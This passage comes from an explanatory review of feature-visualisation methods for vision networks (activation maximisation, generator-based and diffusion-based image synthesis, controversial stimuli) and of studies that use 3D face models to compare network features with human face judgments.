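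Researchers can also look at the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, but these are ambiguous. If one shows a lawn mower on grass, the unit might detect the mower, the grass or both. The top few photographs may also show only one of several kinds of image that activate the unit.

### Changing the pixels directly

Let a(x) be the unit's response to image x. Activation maximisation looks for the image that makes a(x) as large as possible, usually by gradient ascent. At each step, the program computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the response, then moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it:

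xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

where ε sets the size of the step. Training a network works in much the same way, except that here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), shows the image generated for the "bell pepper" unit of CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet. The image looks like noise, yet CaffeNet classifies it as a bell pepper. As in adversarial examples, many tiny pixel changes add up to a strong response without forming an object.

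The first remedies were hand-designed constraints. A program can maximise a(x) − R(x), where the penalty R(x) is high if neighbouring pixels differ a lot, or it can blur or shift the image slightly before each step. These constraints made the colours and textures more natural, but the "bell pepper" images showed scattered pieces of pepper. We can't tell from such an image whether the network has learned only the shiny skin, or whether adding more skin was easier for the search than drawing a whole pepper.

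The image may also fail to show what is special about the unit. Suppose the search raises the logit for "hartebeest" from 5 to 20, while the logit for "impala", a similar antelope, rises from 4 to 21. The network now classifies the image as "impala", despite the higher hartebeest logit. If these were the only two classes, the log probability of "hartebeest" would have fallen from −0.31 to −1.31. Maximising the log probability instead of the logit avoids this, because the search then favours features that separate the two animals.

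### Searching the latent space of a generator

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) replaced the hand-made constraints with a generator trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from their activations in fc6, the first fully connected layer of CaffeNet. These 4,096 activations serve as the latent vector.

The generator was trained to rebuild a photograph so that the new image had similar pixels, produced similar values in CaffeNet's last pooling layer, and could not be told from a real photograph by a discriminator. CaffeNet did not change during this training.

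To make an image for unit h of a network, the program searches for the latent vector

y* = argmax_y (Φₕ(G(y)) − λ‖y‖)

where G(y) is the generated image and Φₕ is the unit's response to it. The penalty λ‖y‖ discourages extreme vectors, and Nguyen and colleagues found that a small weight of 0.005 worked best. They also kept each number in y between 0 and an upper limit based on its values for real photographs, which improved the images substantially.

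As in *GANalyze*, the program traces the response back through both networks to the latent vector y. A small change in y alters many pixels together, so the search can enlarge or rotate a whole object, which is very hard to do one pixel at a time.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried generators that rebuild images from other layers. The generators for convolutional layers tended to produce repeated fragments. The researchers suggest this happens because each value in such a layer describes only a small area, so the search has to coordinate many areas without any value that represents the whole picture. The fc6 generator gave the best images, and they used it for all later tests.

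The researchers picked the search settings that produced the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly a unit responded to its image and how recognisable the image was. Choosing settings by eye makes the images easier to interpret, but it may favour images that match what the researchers expect.

### Networks and units the generator had not seen

Training a generator for every network would take a lot of computation, so Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the same generator would work for other networks. It produced clear pictures for an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 types of place, although the generator had been trained on ImageNet, which mostly shows objects. The pictures were less sharp for a network trained on videos of 101 human activities. That network's architecture also differed from CaffeNet's, so either the architecture or the unfamiliar subject matter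 could be responsible.

Results from GoogLeNet and a 50-layer ResNet, both trained on ImageNet, help to separate these explanations. The pictures were worse for both networks than for CaffeNet, and worst for the ResNet, whose architecture differs more from CaffeNet's. Architecture therefore seems to matter, but both networks are also much deeper than CaffeNet, which may make it harder to trace the response back to the image. In either case, a blurry picture from one network and a sharp one from another would be poor evidence that the first has learned less.

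The generator also worked for many units below the output layer. People had looked at the parts of photographs that activated one unit in the network trained on places, and concluded that it responded to television screens. The generated images suggested that it also responded to people on television. But the generator drew human and animal faces badly, so its images are less reliable for units that detect faces.

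The video network is a good example of following up on a generated image with a test. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) reports that successive frames of the videos generated for this network did not join up smoothly, which suggested that the network ignores the order of frames. The researchers confirmed this by shuffling the frames of real videos, which hardly changed the network's answers.

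### Finding more than one kind of image

These searches tended to end at similar images wherever they started. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, nearly every generated image was a close-up of a single plant on a green background, much like the nine photographs that activated the unit most. Photographs of cardoons in general are far more varied.

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, addressed this by giving the search a learned model of which latent vectors are typical. Writing h for the latent vector, each step becomes

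hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + ε₁(R(hₜ) − hₜ) + ε₂ · ∂ log p(c | G(hₜ))/∂hₜ + noise

The second term moves the latent vector towards typical ones, and the third moves it towards ones whose images the classifier assigns to class c. The noise helps the search move from one image to another.

Here R is a network trained to remove noise added to a latent vector. Its correction moves the vector towards more typical ones. For example, suppose h is a single number drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and the added noise has a variance of 0.01. If the noisy value is 2, the best correction gives 2/1.01, or about 1.98, which is slightly closer to the most likely value, 0. Dividing this change by 0.01 gives −1.98, very close to the exact slope of the log probability at 2, which is −2.

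A separate repair network did not improve the images much. The version that worked best generates an image from h and uses CaffeNet-style features of that image as R(h), so h has to be recoverable from the image. Its training used no added noise, which weakens the mathematical justification for the step. The search also used almost no noise, so most of the extra variety seems to come from the learned model rather than from randomness.

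The benefit is clearest for a unit in AlexNet's fifth layer that earlier researchers had identified as a face detector. The new images showed human faces from several angles, dog faces, masks, and houses whose windows resembled eye sockets. A tester who had seen only one image of a human face would not have thought to try houses.

Even so, the generated images were less varied than photographs. A standard measure of similarity between images of the same class, where lower means more varied, averaged 0.23 for the generated images and 0.10 for ImageNet photographs. The weight ε₁ also has to be set carefully, because the search stayed at one image when ε₁ was zero and moved through ordinary images that had little to do with the class when it was too high.

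### Images on which two networks disagree

The quantity to maximise can also depend on two networks. This is useful for finding how they differ, because two accurate networks give the same answer for most ordinary photographs.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, searched for images that network A assigns to one class and network B to another. If A reports a 7 and no 3, while B reports a 3 and no 7, at least one of them must be wrong, whatever the picture shows. Their score for such an image is

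c = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

where p_A(7) is the probability that A gives to the presence of a 7. If A gives 0.9 for a 7 and 0.1 for a 3, while B gives 0.8 for a 3 and 0.3 for a 7, the score is the smallest of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. This falls short of the 0.75 that Golan and colleagues required. Taking the minimum means that one very confident network can't make up for an undecided one.

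They started from random noise and changed the pixels directly, without a generator. For two ordinary digit classifiers, the resulting images usually looked meaningless to people, which is evidence against both classifiers as models of human vision. Even a classifier trained on many non-digit images detected digits in such patterns.

The images changed when one of the two networks was Analysis by Synthesis, a model that has a variational autoencoder for each digit and classifies an image by how likely it is under each one. Most of the images then showed a recognisable digit, which matched this model's classification. The images were made without a generator, so the digit's shape must have come from the networks under test.

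Golan and colleagues then asked 30 people to judge which digits were present in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary test digits. Analysis by Synthesis predicted their judgments best overall, but the standard classifiers did better on the ordinary digits alone, so the ranking depends on the mix of images. In a similar test with 60 people and classifiers for CIFAR-10, the best model was a CNN trained both to classify images and to estimate how likely they are. No model in either test predicted a person's judgments as well as other people's judgments did.

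### Disagreements found with a diffusion model

For ordinary photo classifiers, a pixel search would mostly produce noise. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, therefore searched for disagreements with Stable Diffusion. They used a version of the denoising process that adds no randomness after the start, so the image x depends only on the starting noise and the text inputs. The program adjusts all of these, at every denoising step, to maximise

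p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)

which is the difference between the probabilities that classifiers f and g give to class y. It starts from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name. The search can then move away from anything a person would have written in a prompt, while Stable Diffusion keeps the picture fairly natural.

One search compared CLIP, used as an ImageNet classifier, with ConvNeXt-B, a CNN trained on ImageNet. It found images that CLIP confidently assigned to a given class but ConvNeXt-B did not.

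| CLIP's answer | What the image showed |
|---|---|
| Waffle iron | Waffles |
| Steel arch bridge | A stone arch bridge |
| Wooden spoon | A spoon on a wooden table |
| Space bar | The words "space bar" against a background of outer space |

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with the text of each class name, and in all four cases it seems to respond to parts of the name. Augustin and colleagues then searched LAION-5B, a large web collection, for real images matching descriptions of these mistakes, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them. One of these mistakes, labelling a viaduct as a steel arch bridge, occurred on 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts.

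Augustin and colleagues also compared two vision transformers, one of which had been trained to resist adversarial changes. Images that the resistant network accepted and the ordinary one rejected kept the object's shape but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. The researchers take this as confirmation that resistant networks rely more on shape. The pictures alone are weaker evidence for this than the web images are for CLIP's mistakes, because a pattern too faint to see might also have lowered the ordinary network's confidence.

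When two networks disagree, both can be wrong. A ConvNeXt-B classified empty wine glasses as "goblet", while a vision transformer classified them as "red wine". According to Augustin and colleagues, both were wrong because ImageNet has no class for empty wine glasses.

DiG-IN can also generate images for single units, here in the last layer before the class scores. First, a language model that accepts images lists the objects in the training photographs that activate the unit most. Stable Diffusion then draws each object, and the search starts from the object that gives the strongest average response. For four units that all responded to some kind of water, the search produced images of a different kind for each. None of the units responded strongly to the images made for the other three, so labeling them all "water" would have hidden this difference.

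### Does the picture show the unit or the generator?

A generator may add details that the unit ignores, just as it may add lipstick to a smile that a classifier detects from the mouth's shape. Nguyen and colleagues argued in 2016 that if an image made for the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit detects grass. But their generator learned from photographs in which mowers usually stand on grass, so it might add grass even if the unit ignores it.

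They tested how much the generator determines the picture by training three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and altered copies of those classes. They cut the copied photographs into quarters and shuffled the quarters for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third. They then used the same generator to make images for the units of all three networks. Images for the ordinary classes looked normal, while those for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out detail.

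Two further experiments in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* support this result. Many dog units had produced patches of fur instead of whole dogs, and the "school bus" unit had produced a bus at the edge of the picture. The researchers took five such classes, moved the standard views of each into a new class and trained a network on the enlarged set of classes. The units for the new classes then produced standard views, such as a whole bus with its wheels and windows. In the second experiment, networks trained on only 10% or 25% of ImageNet gave images that were recognisable but worse than those from a well-trained network, so the generator does not make every unit look equally good.

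These controls all concern large differences that affect most of a class. They show that maximizing a unit's activation can overcome the generator's tendency to produce certain images, but not that every detail in an image affects the activation. If the generator adds grass below the mower and the grass doesn't affect the activation, nothing in the search will remove it.

A tester can check a detail's effect by changing only that detail. DiG-IN does this with real photographs, raising or lowering a unit's response while keeping the main object nearly unchanged. In a photograph of a fiddler crab, raising one unit's response added sand and lowering it removed the sand, and the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly. In photographs of a fireboat and an alligator, increasing a feature linked to great white sharks altered only the surface of the water, but the classifier then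 labeled both images "great white shark".

An earlier method that changes pixels directly produced a stronger response from the crab unit, but it did so with artificial patterns and mostly lowered the classifier's confidence in the class. The image that activates a unit most strongly can therefore be one that a generator can't produce. This limitation is acceptable when testing how the unit behaves on photographs, but not when looking for ways to attack the network.

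### Whether the images help people predict a unit's response

If an image shows what activates a unit, people who have seen it should be able to predict how the unit will respond to new images. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* with 323 people recruited online and two of the researchers.

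Each participant saw nine reference images for a unit of InceptionV1, a CNN trained on ImageNet. Next to them were two copies of a photograph that strongly activated the unit. A square patch covered part of each copy, placed where it lowered the unit's response most in one and least in the other. The participant had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. For example, if the reference images suggest that a unit detects dogs' heads, the right choice is the copy in which the head is visible.

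The references were synthetic images, natural photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important area. A fifth group saw no references. Each group had 50 online participants, and the test covered 18 units from nine layers.

People chose correctly 67% of the time with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with the other kinds of reference, and 60% with no references. Guessing would score 50%. Synthetic images therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs did. The two researchers, who knew the task well, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

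Even the 60% could be reached without any knowledge of the unit, because always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored about 63%. The references therefore added about 4 points to what this simple strategy could achieve.

The test may have favoured natural references slightly. The patched photographs were the ones that activated each unit most, and the natural references were the next strongest, so the two sets probably resembled each other. The patches were also 40% of the image's width, too large to separate a dog's eye from the rest of its face. Synthetic images are supposed to help with this kind of distinction.

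The synthetic images came from a method that Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2017, which optimises each image under hand-made constraints, without a learned generator. The result therefore doesn't apply directly to the images of Nguyen and colleagues or to DiG-IN. A generator's more natural images might be easier for people to interpret. But a generator may also draw a whole dog's face around the eye because the two usually occur together, which would make the synthetic image as ambiguous as a photograph. Repeating the task with images from a generator, and with smaller patches, would show which effect is stronger.

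## Following factors through the layers and comparing networks with people

An image made for a single unit suggests what the unit detects, but the network may not use that unit to reach its answer. To separate what a layer represents from what the network uses, a tester needs to know exactly how the factors differ between images. Xu and colleagues knew this because they used an engineered 3D face model instead of a learned generator. Later studies used similar face models to test whether networks and people rely on the same features.

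### Training a network on rendered faces

The face model divides each of the 872 scanned faces into two parts. A linear model estimates how age, sex, ethnicity and their combinations change the average face. The remaining difference is the person's residual, and PCA finds the main directions in which the residuals vary. People therefore defined factors such as age, while the components that distinguish individuals come from the scans, much as GANSpace's directions come from a generator.

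To create a new person, the program gives these components random weights and adds the resulting residual to an average face. It does this separately for shape and texture. Shape is the 3D position of each point on the face's surface, and texture is the colour at each point, so texture includes the eyebrows and lips as well as the skin.

Xu and colleagues made 500 random variants for each combination of two sexes and two ethnicities, which gave 2,000 identities. They rendered each one at three ages, with seven expressions, 25 head rotations and 25 lighting directions:

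2,000 × 3 × 7 × 25 × 25 = 26,250,000 images

A 10-layer ResNet trained on a random 60% of the images correctly identified the person in more than 99.9% of the rest. This was a fairly easy test, because almost every test image had a very similar image in the training set, such as the same face with the light 15 degrees further to the left.

In *Using Psychophysical Methods to Understand Mechanisms of Face Identification*, Xu, Garrod and colleagues gave the same kind of network a harder test. For example, they trained it on some people with the head turned by 15 and 30 degrees, and tested it on the same people at −30, −15 and 0 degrees. Accuracy fell considerably when the rotation or lighting was new, and fell most when both were, but it stayed high for new expressions. The network also needed fine detail. It recognised every frontal face at full sharpness, 97% after the researchers removed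 the finest of five levels of detail, and only 16% after they removed the next level too.

### Adding noise to shape or texture

Xu and colleagues tested whether the ResNet relied more on shape or texture by adding random noise to the numbers that define a person's face. They did this for two of the 2,000 identities, making 10,000 versions of each with altered shape and 10,000 with altered texture. The noise was 0.8 times as large as the numbers. The network still identified the right person every time when only the shape changed, but its accuracy fell by about 55% when only the texture changed.

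They then raised the shape noise to five times the level that defines an identity, which made the faces grotesque. The network still accepted 97% of the distorted faces as the first person and 94% as the second.

Xu and colleagues say that people do the opposite, and see a different person when the shape changes but not when the texture does. They base this on earlier studies and did not show their own images to people. Two identities are also a small sample, and the comparison depends on the scale of the noise, since noise of 0.8 might change a picture much more in texture than in shape. The grotesque faces are stronger evidence, because their changes in shape are clearly large.

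The training images may explain the network's behaviour. Either shape or texture was enough to identify a person in them, so the network could use whichever was easier to extract. That was probably texture, because turning the head changes the outline of a face much more than the colour of the lips.

### Mutual information between features and the logit

Xu and colleagues next looked for the parts of the face that affected the logit for the target person. For every surface point and every texture pixel, they computed the mutual information between its value S and the logit R, here written as

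MI(S; R) = H(S) + H(R) − H(S, R)

H is again the uncertainty in bits, and H(S, R) is the uncertainty about both quantities together.

The network's answer would have been no use for shape, because moderate shape noise never changed it.

With continuous values, the uncertainties are hard to estimate directly. Xu and colleagues used a method that replaces each value with its rank and spreads the ranks over a bell curve. For two single numbers with a correlation of ρ after this step, the estimate is

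MI = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.21 bits, and one of 0.9 gives 1.20 bits. The result is a lower bound because the method can miss relationships that change direction. If the logit were highest for the person's real jaw width and fell equally as the jaw got wider or narrower, the correlation would be close to zero and jaw width would seem irrelevant.

For the first person, the important surface points were around the jaw line, mouth and forehead, and the important pixels were around the mouth. For the second, the important features were the shape of the cheeks and the texture of the forehead. The features were the same from all five viewpoints.

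These maps are less exact than the images used to make them because the noise changed the weights of the model's components, and each component can move many points at once. If a component that widens the jaw also raises the forehead, both the jaw and the forehead will share information with the logit, even if the network responds only to the jaw. Knowing all the model's factors doesn't guarantee that every part of the face varies independently.

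### What a layer represents and what the decision uses

The same method can be applied inside the network. Xu and colleagues studied the pooling layer just before the output layer. Mutual information between a facial feature and the layer's activity L shows that the layer represents the feature. To find the represented features that also affect the decision, they computed the redundancy:

Red(S; L; R) = MI(S; L) + MI(S; R) − MI(S; R, L)

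The last term is the information L and R together provide about the feature. Two examples with fair coins show how the formula works. In the first, S is a fair coin, and L and R are both copies of it. In the second, L and R are independent fair coins, and S is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| Case | MI(S; L) | MI(S; R) | MI(S; R, L) | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
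| L and R are copies of S | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| S = L XOR R | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

With copies, L and R share one bit about S. With XOR, neither alone gives any information about S, but together they determine it. The formula subtracts the information available only from both together from the information they share. If a feature consisted of one coin of each kind, the result would be 0, although L and R would share one bit about it. A positive result therefore shows that L and R share some information about the feature, but they may also share some when the result is zero or negative.

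The formula also adds nothing if L is the whole layer. The network computes R from this layer, so R contains no information about the face that L lacks. MI(S; R, L) then equals MI(S; L), and the redundancy is MI(S; R), which Xu and colleagues had already mapped. The formula becomes useful when L is only part of the layer. They ran PCA on the layer's activity and examined the first six components.

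These components represented many features of shape and texture, but only some of those features were related to the decision. For both people, the relevant shape features were mainly in the second component. The relevant texture features were mainly in the first component for the first person and the third component for the second person. The component with the most variation was therefore often not the one most relevant to the decision.

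The six components account for only 26% to 30% of the variation in the layer, so other components may also matter. A component can also share information with the output layer without affecting it, because another component carries the same feature. A tester could check whether a component affects the output by fixing that component at its average and recomputing the output, which takes a single step from this layer.

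Xu and colleagues also compared the layer's activity across viewpoints. Images from the same viewpoint produced similar activity with shape noise, but the viewpoints did not form separate groups with texture noise. The researchers concluded that the layer's response to shape depends on viewpoint while its response to texture does not.

Both sets of images show the same two people from the same five angles and differ only in their noise. A simpler explanation may be that texture noise changes the activity so much that it hides the effect of viewpoint, while shape noise is too weak to do so. Aubry and Russell's shares of variation had the same limitation. Repeating the comparison with several levels of noise would show whether this is the reason.

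### Predicting people's ratings from a network

Xu and colleagues suggested that redundancy could also measure which features two networks share. Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) made this kind of comparison between networks and people in *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*.

Fourteen people rated how much random rendered faces looked like four of their colleagues, whom they pictured from memory. On each trial, a participant saw six faces, chose the one most like the colleague, and rated the likeness from 1 to 6. Each participant did 1,800 trials per colleague.

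Daube et al. then trained five networks on faces from a similar 3D model, built from 357 scans. The training images included the four colleagues. All five had the same ResNet encoder but were trained on different tasks.

| Network | Task |
|---|---|
| Triplet | Place images of one person close together and images of different people far apart |
| Identity classifier | Name the person |
| Multiple classifier | Name the person and other factors, such as age, expression and pose |
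| Autoencoder | Rebuild the image |
| View-invariant autoencoder | Rebuild the face as seen from the front, whatever its pose |

To compare a network with a participant, they ran the rated faces through the network and took the activations of its most compressed layer. They fitted a weighted sum of these activations to the participant's ratings on 1,600 trials, tested it on the other 200, and repeated this until every trial had been in a test set. They did the same with three simpler descriptions of the faces: the model's shape numbers, its texture numbers, and the first 512 principal components of the pixels.

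The view-invariant autoencoder predicted the ratings best, closely followed by the ordinary autoencoder. Both did about as well as the true shape numbers. The principal components of the pixels came surprisingly close, although they involve no deep network. The texture numbers could not predict the ratings. These results provide some of the human evidence that the experiment of Xu and colleagues lacked, though for a different task, and suggest that their ResNet relied on texture more than people do.

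Good predictions don't prove that a network relies on the same features as a person. Daube and colleagues therefore used partial information decomposition to measure how much information about the ratings each network's predictions shared with the shape numbers. This method measures shared and joint information separately. For the two coin examples, it would give one shared bit in the first case and one joint bit in the second, instead of +1 and −1. The networks that predicted the ratings better also shared more information with the shape numbers. Adding the shape numbers to either autoencoder did not improve its predictions.

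They also reconstructed the face that each participant seemed to have in mind. For each coordinate s of a surface point, they fitted a line to the ratings r:

s = b₀ + b₁r

The slope b₁ shows how the point moves as the faces become more like the colleague. Exaggerating all the slopes by the right amount produces a face that the participant should find very similar to that colleague. Faces were also produced this way from the networks' predicted ratings, and the view-invariant autoencoder's were the closest to those produced from the participants' ratings.

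Participants differed in consistent ways, and these models predicted a person's ratings better than other people's ratings did. This is partly because Daube and colleagues fitted the weights to each participant separately. The result therefore shows that the autoencoder's code contains the information a person uses, but not that the network would judge faces like a person without this fitting.

### New viewpoints, ages and sexes

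All the rated faces looked straight ahead, which made the ratings easy to predict from pixels. Daube et al. therefore tested the models on new images of the four colleagues, made by turning the heads 30 degrees to either side, aging the faces to 80, or changing their sex. Other images exaggerated either the parts of the face that had mattered for recognition or the remaining parts. Another 12 people who knew the colleagues saw each image for half a second and said whom it resembled.

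The principal components of the pixels matched people's answers much less well when the head turned. The view-invariant autoencoder matched them best overall. It was only slightly better than the ordinary autoencoder on frontal faces, but clearly better on turned ones. The face model's shape numbers matched even better on turned heads, but they describe the face itself and don't change with the camera angle.

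This is good evidence against the pixel model and weaker evidence for the autoencoder. The turned heads were not used to fit the weights to people's ratings, but the autoencoder had already been trained to turn faces to the front from exactly these angles. Its oldest training faces were 65, and the pixel components did slightly better than the autoencoder on the 80-year-old faces. People could also answer that a face resembled none of the colleagues, whereas the models always had to choose one.

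### Distance in a face model and perceived similarity

Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2022), in *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance*, asked whether distance in a face model can itself predict how different two faces look. They used the Basel Face Model, a widely used 3D model built by PCA from 200 scans. Each face is a point in a space with the average face at its centre. If two faces lie at distances r₁ and r₂ from the centre, with an angle θ between them, the distance between them is

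d = √(r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂ cos θ)

Two faces each 20 units from the average face, in directions at right angles to each other, are 28.3 units apart. A second pair, the average face and a face 28.3 units from it, has the same separation. If only distance matters, the faces in each pair should look equally different, even though the second pair includes the average face, which some theories of face perception treat as special.

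Jozwik and colleagues made 232 pairs of faces covering combinations of eight angles and eight distances from the centre. On a large touchscreen, 26 people arranged the pairs by how different the two faces looked, and drew a line below which the faces seemed to show the same person. The distance d predicted their judgments well, and the angle added little. People often judged two faces to be the same person even when d was moderately large.

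The relationship was nearly linear, but people were most sensitive at moderate distances and distinguished less well between pairs that were nearly identical or extremely different. Equal steps in a face model therefore don't always look equal to people, and a tester who compares people with a network across a series of faces has to allow for this.

Jozwik and colleagues compared 16 ways of predicting the judgments. A VGG network trained to identify people in photographs predicted them best, but distance in the Basel Face Model was competitive with deep networks, and so was GIST, a simple summary of the patterns in an image. The different models' predictions correlated at 0.81 on average, so the test could not separate the models well. All the faces were frontal and had the same lighting, which Jozwik and colleagues acknowledge made it harder to reject models that work from the image.

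### Choosing faces on which the models disagree

Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, addressed this problem with controversial stimuli, which were pairs of faces chosen because the models made conflicting predictions about how different the two faces look. They also used random pairs. Altogether, 864 people judged frontal faces from the Basel Face Model, turned faces from the same model, or realistic faces from StyleGAN3, a successor to StyleGAN2.

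They compared six networks with the same VGG-16 architecture. Two learned to identify people and two were variational autoencoders. In each case, one network learned from rendered faces and the other from photographs. The fifth classified ImageNet objects. The sixth learned inverse rendering, which means estimating the numbers that the face model used to make an image. There are 508 of these, including 199 for shape, 199 for texture and only three for the direction of the light. To stop the large groups from dominating, the training loss averages the squared errors within each group before adding the groups together:

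Loss = Σ_g (1/d_g) Σₖ (ŷ_gₖ − y_gₖ)² / σ_gₖ²

Here d_g is the number of values in group g, ŷ is the network's estimate, y is the true value, and σ² puts the values on a comparable scale.

On each trial, a person ranked six pairs from least to most different. Guo and colleagues used a rank correlation to measure how well a model's ranking agreed with the person's. If a model swaps two neighbouring pairs and ranks the other four as the person did, the correlation is 0.94. Unlike Daube and colleagues, they didn't fit any weights to the judgments. They only chose each network's best layer, using other participants' data.

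The table lists the networks in the leading group for each kind of face.

| Test faces | Random pairs | Controversial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Face Model, frontal | No significant differences | Inverse rendering, object classification, and both networks trained on photographs of faces |
| Basel Face Model, turned | Inverse rendering, identification trained on rendered faces, autoencoder trained on photographs | Inverse rendering, autoencoder trained on photographs |
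| StyleGAN3 | Identification trained on photographs | Identification trained on photographs, object classification |

Across all tests combined, the inverse rendering network, the identification network trained on photographs, and the object classification network did best, with no significant difference between them. None of the six networks predicted people's judgments as well as the consistency of those judgments would allow.

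The autoencoders' results qualify the earlier finding of Daube and colleagues. The autoencoder trained on rendered faces did poorly even on rendered faces, and the one trained on photographs did well on the Basel Face Model but not on StyleGAN3. The studies don't contradict each other directly, because Daube and colleagues fitted their predictions to each person and their best network had to ignore pose. The inverse-rendering network is similar in that it has to separate pose from face shape.

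The ranking also depended on the generator. The inverse-rendering network, trained on the Basel Face Model, did best on faces from that model, while the identification network trained on photographs did best on realistic faces from StyleGAN3. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of these differences may come from the similarity between training and test images rather than from the task. They might have concluded that people infer the causes of an image if they had used only the Basel Face Model, or that people learn to tell individuals apart if they had used only StyleGAN3.

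The layer that best matched human similarity judgments also depended on the type of face image. Middle layers did best on frontal rendered faces, while late layers did best on StyleGAN3 faces in the two leading networks, so no single layer matches those judgments in general.

### Controlling objects with concepts derived from people

There is no equivalent of the Basel Face Model for all objects. One alternative is to derive the factors from people's judgments and use them to control a learned generator, as Wei, Zou and colleagues (2024) did in *CoCoG*. They started with a public dataset of choices in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out.

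Their program converts CLIP's features for each image into 42 numbers, which represent concepts such as "baked food", "plant" or "decorative". The similarity S of two objects is the dot product of their concept numbers. For three objects i, j and k, the probability that i and j are the most similar pair, which makes k the odd one out, is

p = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ))

If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the model expects people to pick k 67% of the time.

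The best version predicted 64.07% of people's choices. Guessing would score 33.33%, and the estimated maximum, given how much people disagree, is 67.22%. An earlier method scored 63.27%. On objects left out of training, accuracy was 59.55%.

One diffusion model turns the 42 concept numbers into CLIP features, and a version of Stable Diffusion turns those features into an image. A tester can raise the number for "plant" without changing the others. Wei and colleagues used this to change an object gradually so that, according to the model, people would find it more like one reference picture than another.

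They describe this as manipulating human judgments, but it remains a prediction because they did no experiments with people. They controlled the images with a simpler version than the best-scoring one, and it predicted 61.90% of choices. They used their own program to check that the images matched the requested concepts, but it wouldn't detect an unwanted change outside the 42 numbers. For now, the method is better suited to proposing images for experiments with people than to replacing those experiments.

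### Can a network and a person use the same algorithm?

If many photographs of horses carry the same watermark, a network could label them all as people do by using the watermark as a shortcut.

In *Degrees of Algorithmic Equivalence between the Brain and its DNN Models* (2022), Schyns, Snoek and Daube distinguish three degrees of similarity between a network and a brain. At the first, the network and the brain give the same responses. At the second, the same image features produce those responses. At the third, they also process these features in the same way. *Researchers propose a roadmap*, the University of Glasgow's description of the paper, gives a practical reason to look beyond the first degree. A network that only copies human behaviour may create the illusion that it works.

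The case for a generative model rests on the second degree, in which two systems use the same feature. To show this, a researcher has to know the feature's value in every image and vary it separately from the others, which ordinary photographs rarely allow. Daube and colleagues argue that researchers must do this before comparing algorithms, because otherwise they may compare how a brain processes the shape of a horse with how a network processes a watermark.

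One objection is that generated images and photographs differ only in the degree to which they separate factors. People can label the features of photographs, and some of those features will vary independently in a large, diverse collection. A generative model controls only the factors it contains. In the face model, a shape component moves many points together, so a network that uses the jaw and a person who uses the chin could both seem to use the same component.

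The objection seems right, but the difference in degree can still be decisive. On frontal faces, the principal components of the pixels seemed almost as good a model of people as the autoencoders, and only images of the same faces turned by a known angle distinguished the two. The results from StyleGAN3 suggest that researchers should also repeat such tests with more than one generator before claiming that a network and a person use the same features.

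The third degree requires following the same features through a network's layers and through the brain over time, to see where each system combines or discards them. Neither these tests nor the comparison of features by Daube and colleagues does this.
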